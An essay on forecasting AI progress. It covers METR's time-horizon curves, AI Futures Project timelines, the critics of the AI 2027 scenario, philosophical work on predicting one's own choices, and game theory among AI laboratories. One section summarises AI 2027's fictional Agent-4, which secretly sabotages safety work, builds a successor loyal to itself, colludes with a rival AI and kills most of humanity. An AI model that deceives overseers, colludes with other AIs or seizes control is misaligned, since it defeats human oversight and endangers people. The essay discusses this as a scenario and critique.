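# Forecasting AI progress when institutions decide its course

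## What AI forecasts predict, and how a forecast differs from a plan

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when AI systems will gain certain abilities and what will follow. Researchers survey experts, run prediction markets, extend measured trends and write detailed stories about the coming years. Much of the work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, reports that over five years expert forecasts of AGI's arrival moved from around mid-century towards the near term.

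Some of the governments, investors and AI companies that read AI forecasts also decide how fast AI develops. Critics object that people who could choose AI's course are predicting it instead. Whether this objection holds depends partly on what a forecast claims.

### From a measurement to a date

Many AI forecasts start from a capability curve, which extends a measured trend in what AI systems can do into the future. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, maintains a widely used one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure it tracks, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability.

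The procedure is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent (a language model with tools, running in a loop) then attempts each task six times. Long tasks defeat it more often than short ones, so METR fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon, such a curve has the form

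p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, whatever β is, and that *h* is the number METR publishes.

METR gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed lacked background knowledge, much like new hires. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do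 a professional's working day.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR has not fitted an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowing and because small differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings. That choice seems sensible, but it means the fitted curve can't indicate when the trend might bend. Anyone who extends the curve is assuming that people will keep supplying what has sustained the trend so far, including money and chips.

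When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, which is reassuring. But since May 2026, METR has marked any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable, because its tasks are too short to test horizons that long.

To turn a curve into a date, a forecaster needs a milestone. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios and forecasts, uses one called Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Suppose this requires a horizon of one working month, or 160 hours. Reaching that from the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues measured for OpenAI's o3 model would take about six and a half doublings, which is a little under four years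 at seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at four months. The 160-hour threshold is also a guess. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and it now also considers AI companies' revenue and the speed-up of their programmers.

So much is uncertain that an honest forecast gives a range of dates. A timeline here means a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. In the project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, put 60% on Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, leaving 20% for later or never. Headlines tend to report only the median, the date with half the probability on either side. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring of 2026. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from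 Forethought, another research group, argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin the date down, so plans should account for the whole distribution.

### One milestone, five kinds of statement

OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook for business forecasters, says that companies confuse the three things in its title. A forecast is the most accurate prediction that the available information allows. A goal is what somebody would like to happen. A plan responds to both by identifying the actions that will make the forecast match the goal. For example, a manager who forecasts falling sales is expected to try to prevent the fall.

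For AI it helps to split forecasts further and to add the scenario. Here is Automated Coder in each form, with invented numbers.

| Form | The statement |
|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast | "There is a 50% chance that some company has an Automated Coder by the end of 2028." |
| Conditional forecast | "The chance is 60% if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and 10% if the United States and China agree to slow it." |
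| Scenario | "In March 2028 a Californian company finds that it no longer needs its programmers, and keeps quiet about it until summer." |
| Target | "No company should have an Automated Coder before 2032." |
| Plan | "From January 2027 both governments will license large training runs and inspect data centres, so that no company has an Automated Coder before 2032." |

The two forecasts in the table fit together. An unconditional forecast already averages over everything people might decide, so it contains a forecast of their decisions. Suppose that the forecaster puts the chance of a deliberate slowdown (a decision by companies or governments to develop AI more slowly than they could) at 20%. Then

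0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

A second forecaster might think that a slowdown would achieve nothing, put the chance at 50% with or without one, and publish the same headline figure. The two forecasters would give opposite advice to a minister considering a slowdown, but the minister could not tell this from the figure. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts in general. They argue that a decision-maker who is given a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. They want forecasters to state how timelines change under different policies.

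A forecast of what happens if governments slow AI doesn't necessarily measure the effect of slowing it. Governments might act only after alarming progress. Most cases with a slowdown would then be ones in which Automated Coder was already close, and the forecast would make the slowdown look less effective than it is.

Professionals also mix up these forms. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if only technology held them back. Its supplementary documents implied that it had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. It has since chosen to forecast when milestones would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Halstead's 60% is therefore a conditional forecast, and anyone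 who thinks a slowdown is possible should expect a later date than his.

Scenarios are harder to classify because people write them for different purposes. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* was a best guess at what would happen. Its successor, *AI 2040*, is subtitled "Plan A" because the group means it as a recommendation. In that story, the American and Chinese governments act, and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human expert, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The document therefore contains a conditional forecast (2030 if nobody acts), a target rather than a prediction (2040), and a plan for getting from one to the other. A scenario can also be useful with no probability attached. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

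### The hurricane comparison

A timeline with a most likely date and a widening band of uncertainty is a track forecast, like the map Americans see on television when a hurricane approaches. A track forecast shows the most likely path and a band of uncertainty that widens with time.

The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* gives the rule for drawing the hurricane map. Forecasters mark where they expect the storm's centre to be at intervals from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Around each point they draw a circle just large enough to have held two-thirds of their errors at that range over the previous five years. The cone is the area these circles sweep out. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius grows from 25 nautical miles at 12 hours to 200 at 120 hours. James Franklin, who once led the Center's hurricane specialists, describes the cone in Scientific American's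 *How to Decode a Hurricane Forecast* as "designed to fail one third of the time". Every storm in a season gets circles of the same size. The circles shrink only when the forecasters' record improves, and by the Center's figures the Atlantic cone is 4–8% smaller in 2026 than it was in 2025.

So the width of the cone measures how wrong forecasters tend to be. It doesn't account for attempts to change the storm's course, because nobody can change it, which is also why nobody blames meteorologists for failing to steer it. Publishing the forecast does reduce the damage, because people who see it board up their windows or leave, and fewer of them die. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, the Center's science operations officer, says that forecasters communicate a range of possibilities, and that a better picture of that range lets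 people in the storm's path make better decisions.

In AI, the damage would be lost jobs, cyberattacks, accidents and, in the worst forecasts, humans losing control of AI. People can prepare for these with safety research, better security and new laws, and a warning gives them time to do so. The comparison works well up to this point.

It is hard to identify a part of AI progress that a forecast's readers cannot change, as they cannot change a storm's track. The natural candidate is the growth of capability, measured by METR's curve or something like it, but that growth partly depends on decisions to buy chips, approve training runs and release models. The people who will make the next such decisions are among the forecast's readers. If they can change the course of capability growth, a forecaster who gives them a date without saying that it depends on their decisions has left out the most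 useful fact about it.

Perhaps people can't change AI's course, or not individually. A laboratory that stops may lose its place to a competitor, and no committee decides which research ideas turn out to work. A single engineer or a small country may have about as little influence over AI's course as over a hurricane's, but the American and Chinese governments could probably change it if they acted together. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project takes a position in between, holding that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

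Forecasters base the width of a hurricane cone on a long record of past errors. No AGI forecast has yet come due, as Sarma and colleagues note, so the width of an AGI timeline rests on judgement. An unconditional timeline also combines uncertainty about the technology with uncertainty about people's decisions. If the head of a leading laboratory reads that AGI will arrive "somewhere between 2028 and 2036", that range depends in part on an estimate of what she herself will do.

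In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) concluded that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society rests largely on differing views of history and technological change, so more technical knowledge may not settle it. They distinguish a "strong" camp, which holds that the transformation is inevitable, from a "weak" camp, which holds that it is likely if superintelligence is feasible and present trends continue. The weak view leaves room for choice because people's decisions can affect whether those trends continue.

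### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts if people can influence that outcome, whereas a hurricane forecast cannot change the hurricane's track. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic illustration in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His imaginary Last National Bank is sound in 1932, with plenty of its money readily available. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue alarms others. No bank can repay everybody at once, so the run makes the bank insolvent. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit.

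By his definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy is false at first and becomes true because of the behaviour it provokes. He added that the prophet will then cite events as proof of having been right. A forecast that comes true is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the situation. A looser definition works better for forecasts stated as probabilities. It counts a forecast as self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the outcome more likely, whether or not the forecast was wrong to begin with. For example, a published forecast of 30% would qualify if it raised the real chance to 40%.

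A self-defeating forecast is the opposite case, in which publishing the forecast makes the outcome less likely. Merton mentioned it only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". If an analyst predicts that the same bank will fail by Friday, but the central bank reads the prediction first and promises to lend whatever is needed, the depositors stay at home and the analyst turns out to be wrong. The prediction and the bank's books are the same as before, but this time the central bank acted on the prediction and had the power to prevent the failure.

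An AI forecast could help bring about what it predicts or help prevent it. Investors who read that Automated Coder is two years away may pay for the data centres that bring it closer, while legislators who read the same forecast may vote to slow AI development. Merton gave an example closer to the first case, in which two nations that believe war is inevitable keep arming against each other until their expectation helps to cause the war. Fisher and Severini see a similar pressure in AI, where the belief that AGI will transform society gives everyone who holds it a reason to develop AGI first.

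Such things can happen, but whether they do, and how much they matter, depends on two questions that need evidence. The first is how far institutions (laboratories, investors, governments) decide AI's course, and how far competition and what turns out to be technically possible determine it. The second is how much forecasts change the decisions institutions do make.

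## The case that forecasting AI is an abdication, and the forecasters' defence

Most of the argument over whether AI forecasters are dodging a choice has been about one scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The story covers the next few years almost month by month. It begins with clumsy AI assistants in 2025 and leads to a superintelligence that, depending on the ending, kills nearly everyone or helps people settle the solar system.

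### The scenario and its two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked at OpenAI until he broke with the company in 2024. People took him seriously as a forecaster because a scenario he wrote in 2021 got a surprising amount right, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who topped RAND's forecasting leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded a group that advises policymakers on AI; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it enjoyable to read. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and threw away whole drafts. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

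The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes research on algorithms 50% faster. By September 2027 Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and algorithms improve about fifty times as fast as they would without AI. DeepCent, the Chinese rival, has a stolen copy of an earlier model and is two months behind. Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 doesn't have the goals they tried to train into it. It does better at some safety work when they add noise to its internals, as if it had been sabotaging that work.

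In *AI 2027*, somebody leaks the researchers' memo, the public is furious, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The American and Chinese systems later agree to a sham peace, and in mid-2030 the AI they jointly create kills most of humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way and humans stay in control.

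The forecasters wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then went back to the committee's vote and wrote the slowdown ending, their guess at how humans would most likely stay in control if they did. They wouldn't recommend many of the choices in either ending, although they do think the committee should vote to slow down.

They also didn't claim to know that all this would happen in 2027, which was their most likely single year. Their medians were later, and Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. But the introduction to *AI 2027* does give predictive accuracy as the goal. In a footnote, they write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that they are not doing so and "hope that what we depict does not come to pass". I see no reason to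 doubt them, but the denial only covers their intentions, and a prophecy can fulfil itself without anyone intending it, as when the depositors in Merton's story brought down a bank they didn't want to fail.

### Saffron Huang's objection and Kokotajlo's reply

Soon after the scenario came out, Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, posted that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She expanded on this with her friend Jessica in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, an episode of the Reboot podcast.

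Huang worries mostly about the forecast's effect on its readers. The forecasters stress their credentials and research, then tell a smooth story in which each event leads to the next, and people who haven't thought much about AI may conclude that the near future is fixed. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found it depressing. She also distrusts drawing one line on a chart and then adding that the error bars are enormous, because readers have already anchored on the line. She would rather the forecasters had named the main drivers of AI progress and explained what people could do about each. She prefers to see the future as constructed rather than predicted, and wishes more people did.

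The story is in fact full of decisions. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and the American president turns him down because America is winning. The safety team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4. Huang's better point is that very few people get to decide, and she finds it bleak that the fate of the species comes down to a couple of committee votes. A reader who isn't on such a committee can finish the story with no idea what to do next.

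By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that his group didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. It would later publish a positive vision and policy recommendations, which would make more sense to people who knew where things were heading by default. He also assumes there are "no adults in the room", so he preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people using their influence in private.

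Huang thought this reasonable but suspected that he underrated his influence, and asked why the group hadn't held the scenario back until the recommendations were ready. The recommendations came out in July 2026, fifteen months after the scenario. Axios reported that the group wants to slow the research down, force more transparency on AI labs, and spread power across more companies and countries. Publishing the scenario first gave readers an earlier warning, but until the recommendations appeared they had a detailed account of the danger and much less about what to do.

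In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo said the worry about self-fulfilling forecasts kept him up at night a bit. AI companies might use the scenario to raise money from investors and go faster, or cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, arguing that China or a careless competitor would otherwise win. His defence was that companies that want to race will find a justification anyway, so the scenario makes little difference to them, while the public gains a lot from knowing where AI is heading. He compared keeping quiet to sitting on a bus heading for a cliff and telling nobody, in case the driver hits the accelerator.

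This defence works only if the scenario influences the public much more than it influences the companies. That is possible, since the companies had already thought about these things and most of the public hadn't. But Kokotajlo offered no evidence in the interview that the two audiences respond this way.

### Borrowed futures, prophets and advocates

In Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that much AI discourse reverses the arrow of time by treating the future as fixed instead of open. Either the machines master us or we master them, and the present matters only as a step towards one of those outcomes. He calls *AI 2027* a fine example of the genre. Farrell thinks that nobody can foresee how technology will develop, and that these scenarios are thought experiments, which he describes as "moderately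 disciplined guesswork". He considers them useful until policymakers mistake them for predictions, at which point they crowd out other possible futures and weaken democratic debate about the choices people have.

Kokotajlo and colleagues could answer that they worked forwards from the present without aiming at any ending. But a minister who takes superintelligence in 2027 as given will see a dispute over copyright or jobs as a distraction, whatever method produced the date. Farrell's scepticism, however, applies to any claim about AI's long-run effects, including the reassuring ones. If nobody can foresee those effects, a government still has to decide whether to license a data centre, and it will base that decision on somebody's guess about them.

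Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, asks who gains from a prediction. She tells a story about Louis XI of France, who planned to have his astrologer thrown out of a window but first asked him when he would die. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and Louis spared him. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, which condenses her book *Prophecy* (2026), Véliz calls many predictions "power plays in disguise" and compares technology executives' forecasts to marketing. Like Merton, she thinks that predictions about society tend to shift reality towards what they predict. In *Prophecy*, an Oxford podcast about the book (Véliz and Green, 2026), she gives the example of a hiring algorithm that rates somebody as unemployable. If every company uses much the same algorithm, nobody hires him, and the vendor can claim that the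 rating was accurate. She concludes that people who give power to prophets give up their right to decide their own future.

Véliz's advice is to ask who benefits if one believes a forecast. This works well against a chief executive who is raising money on the promise of AGI, but less well against Kokotajlo, who has no AI to sell, although he gains influence if people believe him. Some of what Véliz says also helps the forecasters. She tells how Muhammad Ali predicted in 1971 that he would easily beat Joe Frazier, which made Frazier train and fight harder, and Ali lost. Kokotajlo hopes his forecast will likewise provoke readers into preventing what it describes. Véliz also made a forecast herself, which may well be right, when she told The Irish Times that attention to forecasts of doom raises risk because frightened people hand power to those who promise safety.

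Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable models. She agrees with Kokotajlo about the danger but thinks timelines get too much attention. She argues that advocates have known for years that the risk is too high and too close, and that a good policy shouldn't depend on whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2031. She has watched people abandon projects that would have produced results around 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which usually turned out to be worse. She adds that people rarely frame timelines in terms of what anyone could do.

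One reply to Elmore is that most people who could act, including those in governments, don't yet share her view, and that careful forecasts have helped to persuade some of them. Elmore doubts that timelines persuade well, because they frighten newcomers and invite quibbles about dates. Her case depends only on a rough forecast, that catastrophe is likely enough and near enough to justify stopping now. Revising the predicted date is of little use to an advocate who already accepts that forecast, but it might be very useful to a chip regulator with a three-year budget.

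### Why forecast at all

Kokotajlo's best argument is that nobody can steer without some idea of where the present course leads. To decide whether to slow AI down, a government needs a view of what will happen if it doesn't. Forecasting can also turn up new options. In one of the tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, the players had their AIs build reliable lie detectors. A treaty that had looked impossible became feasible, because American and Chinese leaders could question each other's officials every day about whether anybody was breaking it. Kokotajlo told Sun that his group hadn't thought of this before. It is the kind of lever that Huang wanted the scenario to point out.

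This argument supports conditional forecasts much better than unconditional ones, since whether the bus goes over the cliff depends on whether the driver keeps accelerating. Continuing to race takes repeated decisions, so "by default" is misleading when it suggests that the same outcome would follow if everyone did nothing.

Unconditional forecasts are also useful, because most people control none of the decisions that set AI's course. A nurse deciding whether to retrain, or how much to put into her pension, can treat what laboratories and governments will do as part of her circumstances. She needs one number that takes their likely actions into account, and it would be odd to accuse her, or whoever gives her the number, of failing to choose AI's course.

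Warnings can also influence people who do have power, as Ali's prediction influenced Frazier. This is a reason to publish even if the forecaster can affect AI only through readers.

Finally, other people can check a public forecast. Kokotajlo told Sun that many employees of AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy making it happen to write it down. Their expectations shape what they build, but outsiders can't examine those expectations or hold anyone to account for them later. Jessica doubts that a story can be checked so easily. If an event due in November 2025 failed to occur, she expects the authors would reply that the general trend still held. She has a point about the plot, but dated claims about benchmark scores or revenue are fairly easy to check.

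### The abdication argument in premises

The critics don't set out their charge as a formal argument. It could go like this:

1. Decisions by laboratories, investors and governments largely determine how AI develops.
2. The speaker makes some of those decisions or can influence them.
3. Anyone who can influence a decision with grave consequences has a duty to help make it well.
4. Forecasting AI's course leads the speaker, or those who listen, to put less effort into deciding it.
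5. Anyone who predicts her own choice when she could be making it fails in that duty.

Therefore, a speaker who forecasts AI's course fails in a duty.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Measurements of what drives AI progress are relevant to the first. Whether the second is true depends on the speaker. Experiments could test the fourth. The opposite might be true, since a frightening forecast could make people deliberate more. Premises 3 and 5 are normative, and few people would reject the third.

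The conclusion can rest on either of the last two premises. Huang and Véliz mostly rely on the claim that forecasts weaken people's will to decide, so their case depends on evidence of how forecasts affect readers. The claim that predicting one's own choice is a failure in itself needs no such evidence, because it would apply to a laboratory head's forecast even if nobody ever heard it. Philosophers have argued for decades about a very similar claim.

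### Can people predict their own choices?

Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that a person who is still deciding what to do cannot also assign probabilities to her options. Suppose a laboratory head is certain she will choose rationally and has worked out that pausing a training run is better than continuing. She is then certain that she won't continue, so she can no longer regard continuing as open to her, and she has nothing left to decide. She therefore has to stop predicting her choice if she is to keep deliberating about it.

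Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar conclusion in 1977, arguing that a theory of rational decision should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts, because they play no role in the decision. Betting helps show why. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the most she would pay for a ticket that wins a fixed prize if the event happens. Someone who would pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains thinks rain is 30% likely.

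Now take a commuter who would rather drive than cycle, and to whom the difference is worth $10. Offer her a ticket that pays *S* dollars if she cycles, where *S* is more than 10. Once she has the ticket she will cycle and collect, so it is worth her while to pay anything up to *S* − 10. As a share of the prize, her highest price is

q = 1 − 10/S

The price is 50% for a $20 prize and 99% for a $1,000 prize. It reflects how much she dislikes cycling and how large the prize is, not how likely she thought she was to cycle before anyone offered her the bet.

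James Joyce, a philosopher at Michigan, and Alan Hájek both think that people can predict what they are deciding. Levi's argument applies only when people are certain what they will do, and a laboratory head who is 95% sure she will pause still has two options. The betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure such a probability, because the bet changes the act, but the probability could still exist. Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that it can be rational to have these probabilities while deliberating. If a woman thought on Monday that she would probably cycle on Friday, it would be strange for her to lose that opinion as soon as she began to consider whether to cycle, while her husband still thought she probably would.

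More importantly for AI, Joyce adds that a free agent's belief about what she will do helps to make itself true, so she needn't base it on her past behaviour as an observer would. Her colleagues may look at her record and put the chance of a pause at 10%. But if she decides to pause, her decision is evidence enough for her to be confident that she will.

The two sides disagree about whether the laboratory head can have a probability for her own choice, but neither holds that a high probability of continuing is a reason to continue. If a journalist asks why she is continuing and she answers that she always expected to, she hasn't answered the question. This supports a weaker version of premise 5: it is harmless for a person to have a prediction of her own choice, but she fails in her duty if she lets it stand in for a reason.

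In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić considers people who promise to do something that the evidence suggests they won't do, such as give up smoking or stay married for life. A smoker who looked only at the statistics would have to conclude that she'll probably fail, and then she could hardly promise sincerely to quit. Marušić argues that if quitting is up to her, she may believe that she'll do it on the grounds that she has good reason to. If she treated it as a question for statistics, she would be avoiding the decision. By the same reasoning, a laboratory abdicates if it won't promise to stop at a dangerous threshold because laboratories tend to break such promises.

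But people should sometimes predict their own later choices in order to make better ones now. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) imagined Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a book. If he accepts, he could write the review on time, but in fact he never will. If he declines, someone less expert will do it adequately. Many people think he should decline. Similarly, if the head of a laboratory suspects that the pressure to sell a dangerous model would lead her to release it once she had it, she has a reason not to train it.

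She could also bind herself in advance. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, a board member described the old policy as tying the company to the mast, and an executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense with "competitors … blazing ahead". Anthropic could always decide to stop training, but whether stopping would make the world safer depended partly on its competitors. By Marušić's standard, the company could sincerely have kept its promise to stop, but it couldn't have promised that result.

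### The same forecast from four people

Suppose four people each say, "There will probably be an Automated Coder by the end of 2028." They all mean an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers.

When the head of a leading laboratory forecasts AI progress, she is partly predicting her own plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues begin by noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. An outsider who warns of danger does everyone a service, but a laboratory head who gives the same warning is able to change course. If she said instead, "We intend to build an Automated Coder by 2028", people could ask her why, and under what circumstances she would stop. She may still forecast what her competitors will do and how hard the research will prove, since she doesn't decide those.

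An employee at the same laboratory cannot cancel a training run, and if he resigns the company will probably hire somebody else. So most of his forecast is about other people's decisions, and it could well be accurate. But he does decide whether to work on the project, raise concerns or sign a letter. Whether somebody else would do the work affects how much good his resignation would do, but it doesn't settle whether he should do it himself. Kokotajlo was in this position at OpenAI before he left and founded a group to publish forecasts.

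A legislator who says the same thing probably needs the forecast to decide how urgently to act. She needs to know what is likely to happen with her bill and without it. The charge of abdication fits better when she adds that Congress will never pass the bill. She has one vote of 535, so this is mostly a forecast about her colleagues, but if it is also her reason for not introducing the bill, she is helping to make it true.

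The last is an outside analyst with no vote and no laboratory. Premise 2 is nearly false for him, so the charge mostly fails. But he still decides how to publish. He can give only a date or say which decisions it depends on, and he can publish at once or wait until he has something to recommend. Huang's criticism of *AI 2027* makes most sense as a criticism of this decision. Kokotajlo's reply that he didn't expect much influence is then itself a forecast, and how much he owes his readers depends on whether it was correct.

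### When each party can only predict the others

All four cases assume that somebody could choose AI's course, but laboratory heads often reply that none of them can. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI unit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, according to the signatories, no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

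Each of them is then predicting other people, and nobody in the philosophical dispute objects to that. How much those predictions matter depends on what each laboratory would gain by racing. The table shows invented payoffs for one of two laboratories, and the other's payoffs are symmetric.

| | The other laboratory slows | The other laboratory races |
|---|---|---|
| This one slows | 4 | 0 |
| This one races | 3 | 2 |

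If *p* is the probability that the other laboratory slows, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. So two laboratories that each put the chance at 60% will both race, although both would rather have slowed together. At 70%, both would slow. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which a forecast about the other party can determine the outcome.

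If the 3 is changed to a 5, racing against a slow rival becomes the best outcome. Racing is then better whatever the other laboratory does, so forecasting the rival's choice makes no difference to the decision. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the laboratories' situation. A company in that position can't excuse itself by predicting that its rivals will race, since it would race even if they slowed. A company in a stag hunt has a better excuse, but it can also do something useful by convincing the others that it would slow if they did.

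The laboratories' public statements fit the stag hunt more closely, though such statements don't commit them to anything. OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that pacing AI as models grow more capable was in everyone's interest. According to Fortune (2026), the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that would bind every company at the same time and let outsiders verify a slowdown. Such rules would help in either game, because verification raises each laboratory's confidence that the others will slow, and penalties make it less profitable to race while they do.

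The charge changes when the decision is collective. It would be unfair to blame one laboratory head for failing to choose a slowdown that needs several companies and two governments. One can still ask whether she has offered to slow if the others do, said what proof of their slowing she would accept, and supported rules that would hold her to the offer. Signing a letter is a start. If she predicts a race and does none of these things, her defence is much weaker. Marriage, one of Marušić's examples, is similar. Neither partner can decide alone that the marriage will last, but merely predicting that the other will leave is a poor excuse for not trying.

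Governments have more of the power to make such rules, and their officials also try to predict what other governments will do. In a 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause if AI were getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) dispute the common belief that such a slowdown is unworkable. They note that even some supporters of a slowdown believe this. Vance's uncertainty about China was reasonable, but an official who never asks Beijing to pause because he predicts it would refuse is making China's decision as well as his own country's.

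## Theory: when a forecast can be correct although people react to it

Suppose an analyst correctly puts the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 at 30%, but publishing that figure raises the chance to 38%, which makes her forecast wrong. She could allow for the reaction and publish a higher figure, but people would react to that one too. After Merton's essay on self-fulfilling prophecies, social scientists debated whether anyone could make a correct public forecast of human affairs. Two papers published in 1954 gave a mathematical argument that such a forecast is usually possible.

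### A race and an alarm

A response function gives the probability of an event after somebody has published a forecast of it. Call the published probability *f* and the resulting one *g*(*f*). A consistent forecast is one that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that

g(f) = f

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

Take two invented response functions for the same event, an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. In the race, everything depends on whether the leading laboratories start a crash programme. The event has an 80% chance if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. A higher forecast makes each of them more afraid of coming second and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the chance that they start the programme equals *f*. Then

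g(f) = 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.2 + 0.6f

Under alarm, the readers who matter are governments. A higher forecast frightens them, and the chance that they impose a slowdown equals *f*. The event has a 20% chance with a slowdown and an 80% chance without one, so

g(f) = 0.2f + 0.8(1 − f) = 0.8 − 0.6f

If the analyst publishes 0.3, the real chance becomes 0.38 in the race, where higher forecasts speed AI up. Under alarm, where higher forecasts slow AI down, it becomes 0.62, because so low a figure leaves most governments unworried. If she publishes 0.5, she is right in both cases, so nobody could tell from that number which case holds.

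### Why a consistent forecast usually exists

A published price forecast can change the price it predicts. If a ministry predicts expensive wheat, for example, farmers may sow more of it, and the price will then fall short of the prediction. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that there is still a forecast that equals the price it produces if that price, p = R(P), is a continuous and bounded function of the published forecast P (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). Continuous means that a small change in the forecast never makes the price jump, and bounded means that the price stays within limits. Herbert Simon proved much the same in 1954 for election polls, which can change how people vote.

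For a single probability, a short proof uses a square with the published probability along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. The response function is a line from the left edge of the square to the right edge. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the line can't start below the diagonal, where the forecast is 0, or end above it, where the forecast is 1. A line without breaks must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and any forecast at which it does is consistent. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to many quantities at once, such as the probabilities that a timeline gives to different years.

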